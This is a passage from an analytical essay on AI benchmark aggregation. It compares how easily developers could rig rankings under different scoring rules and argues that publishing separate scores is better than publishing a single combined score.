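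The other three rules rank in a different order after normalisation. On MMLU, the mean is the easiest to rig by the raw count, but the median score is the easiest by the normalised figure. The reference value also means something different for each rule. For the median score, it is the number of datasets on which training could lift the model past the required score. For the mean, it is roughly the number of datasets the developer would need if each brought only an average gain. The normalised figures are therefore a doubtful basis for comparing the rules.

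A developer has more reason to cheat with a model that is already close to first place than with a typical one. On BBH, training on at most five tasks could put 0.49% of the models first under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but mean win rate shows no clear advantage in resisting cheating with these strong contenders.

Resistance to cheating is only one reason to choose a rule. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, but its developers chose the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with.

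### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single combined score is that somebody eventually has to choose a model. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a developer to publish several scores and advertise only the best one. Combined scores can be fairly stable, too. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) averages a model's scores for calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), robustness and uncertainty. The order of the models at the top and bottom stayed the same under two other sets of weights.

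A combined score can rank models consistently and still be unsafe to use as a pass mark. *Beyond Hallucinations* treats a combined score of 0.8 or more as suitable for use with minimal supervision. A model with perfect scores for calibration and uncertainty would reach 0.8 with a robustness score of only 0.4. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, would give this model 0.74, below the threshold. Requiring a minimum robustness score would address the problem more directly.

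The argument for a profile of separate scores is strongest when the tests disagree. For two standardised scores with correlation $r$, Sha and Zhao prove that no combination with positive weights can have a correlation with both that is higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

In a selection of 188 well-known models, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, so no combined score can have a correlation above 0.42 with both. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the benchmarks was about 0.5, which raises that limit to 0.87. A combined score may therefore be a reasonable summary for models of very different quality but a poor one for the few that a buyer is seriously considering.

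Separate scores also make double counting easier to notice. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four safety scores for each of 12 models, and two of those scores have a correlation of 0.996. The paper acknowledges that attack success therefore counts twice and uses the total only as a description. But separate scores can look more informative than they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives each of ten models seven scores covering capability, safety and openness, and the models' order depends on the score used, but 13 of the 70 scores are estimates.

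Publishing the separate scores is the better default, because buyers cannot recover them from a total and can calculate a total themselves if they need one. This matters particularly for safety, where the reliability of a single score is so uncertain, and for image defences, where average-case and worst-case leaderboards have different winners. A buyer who needs one number should choose the weights and any minimum scores before looking at the results, because otherwise it is too easy to pick weights that favour a preferred model.
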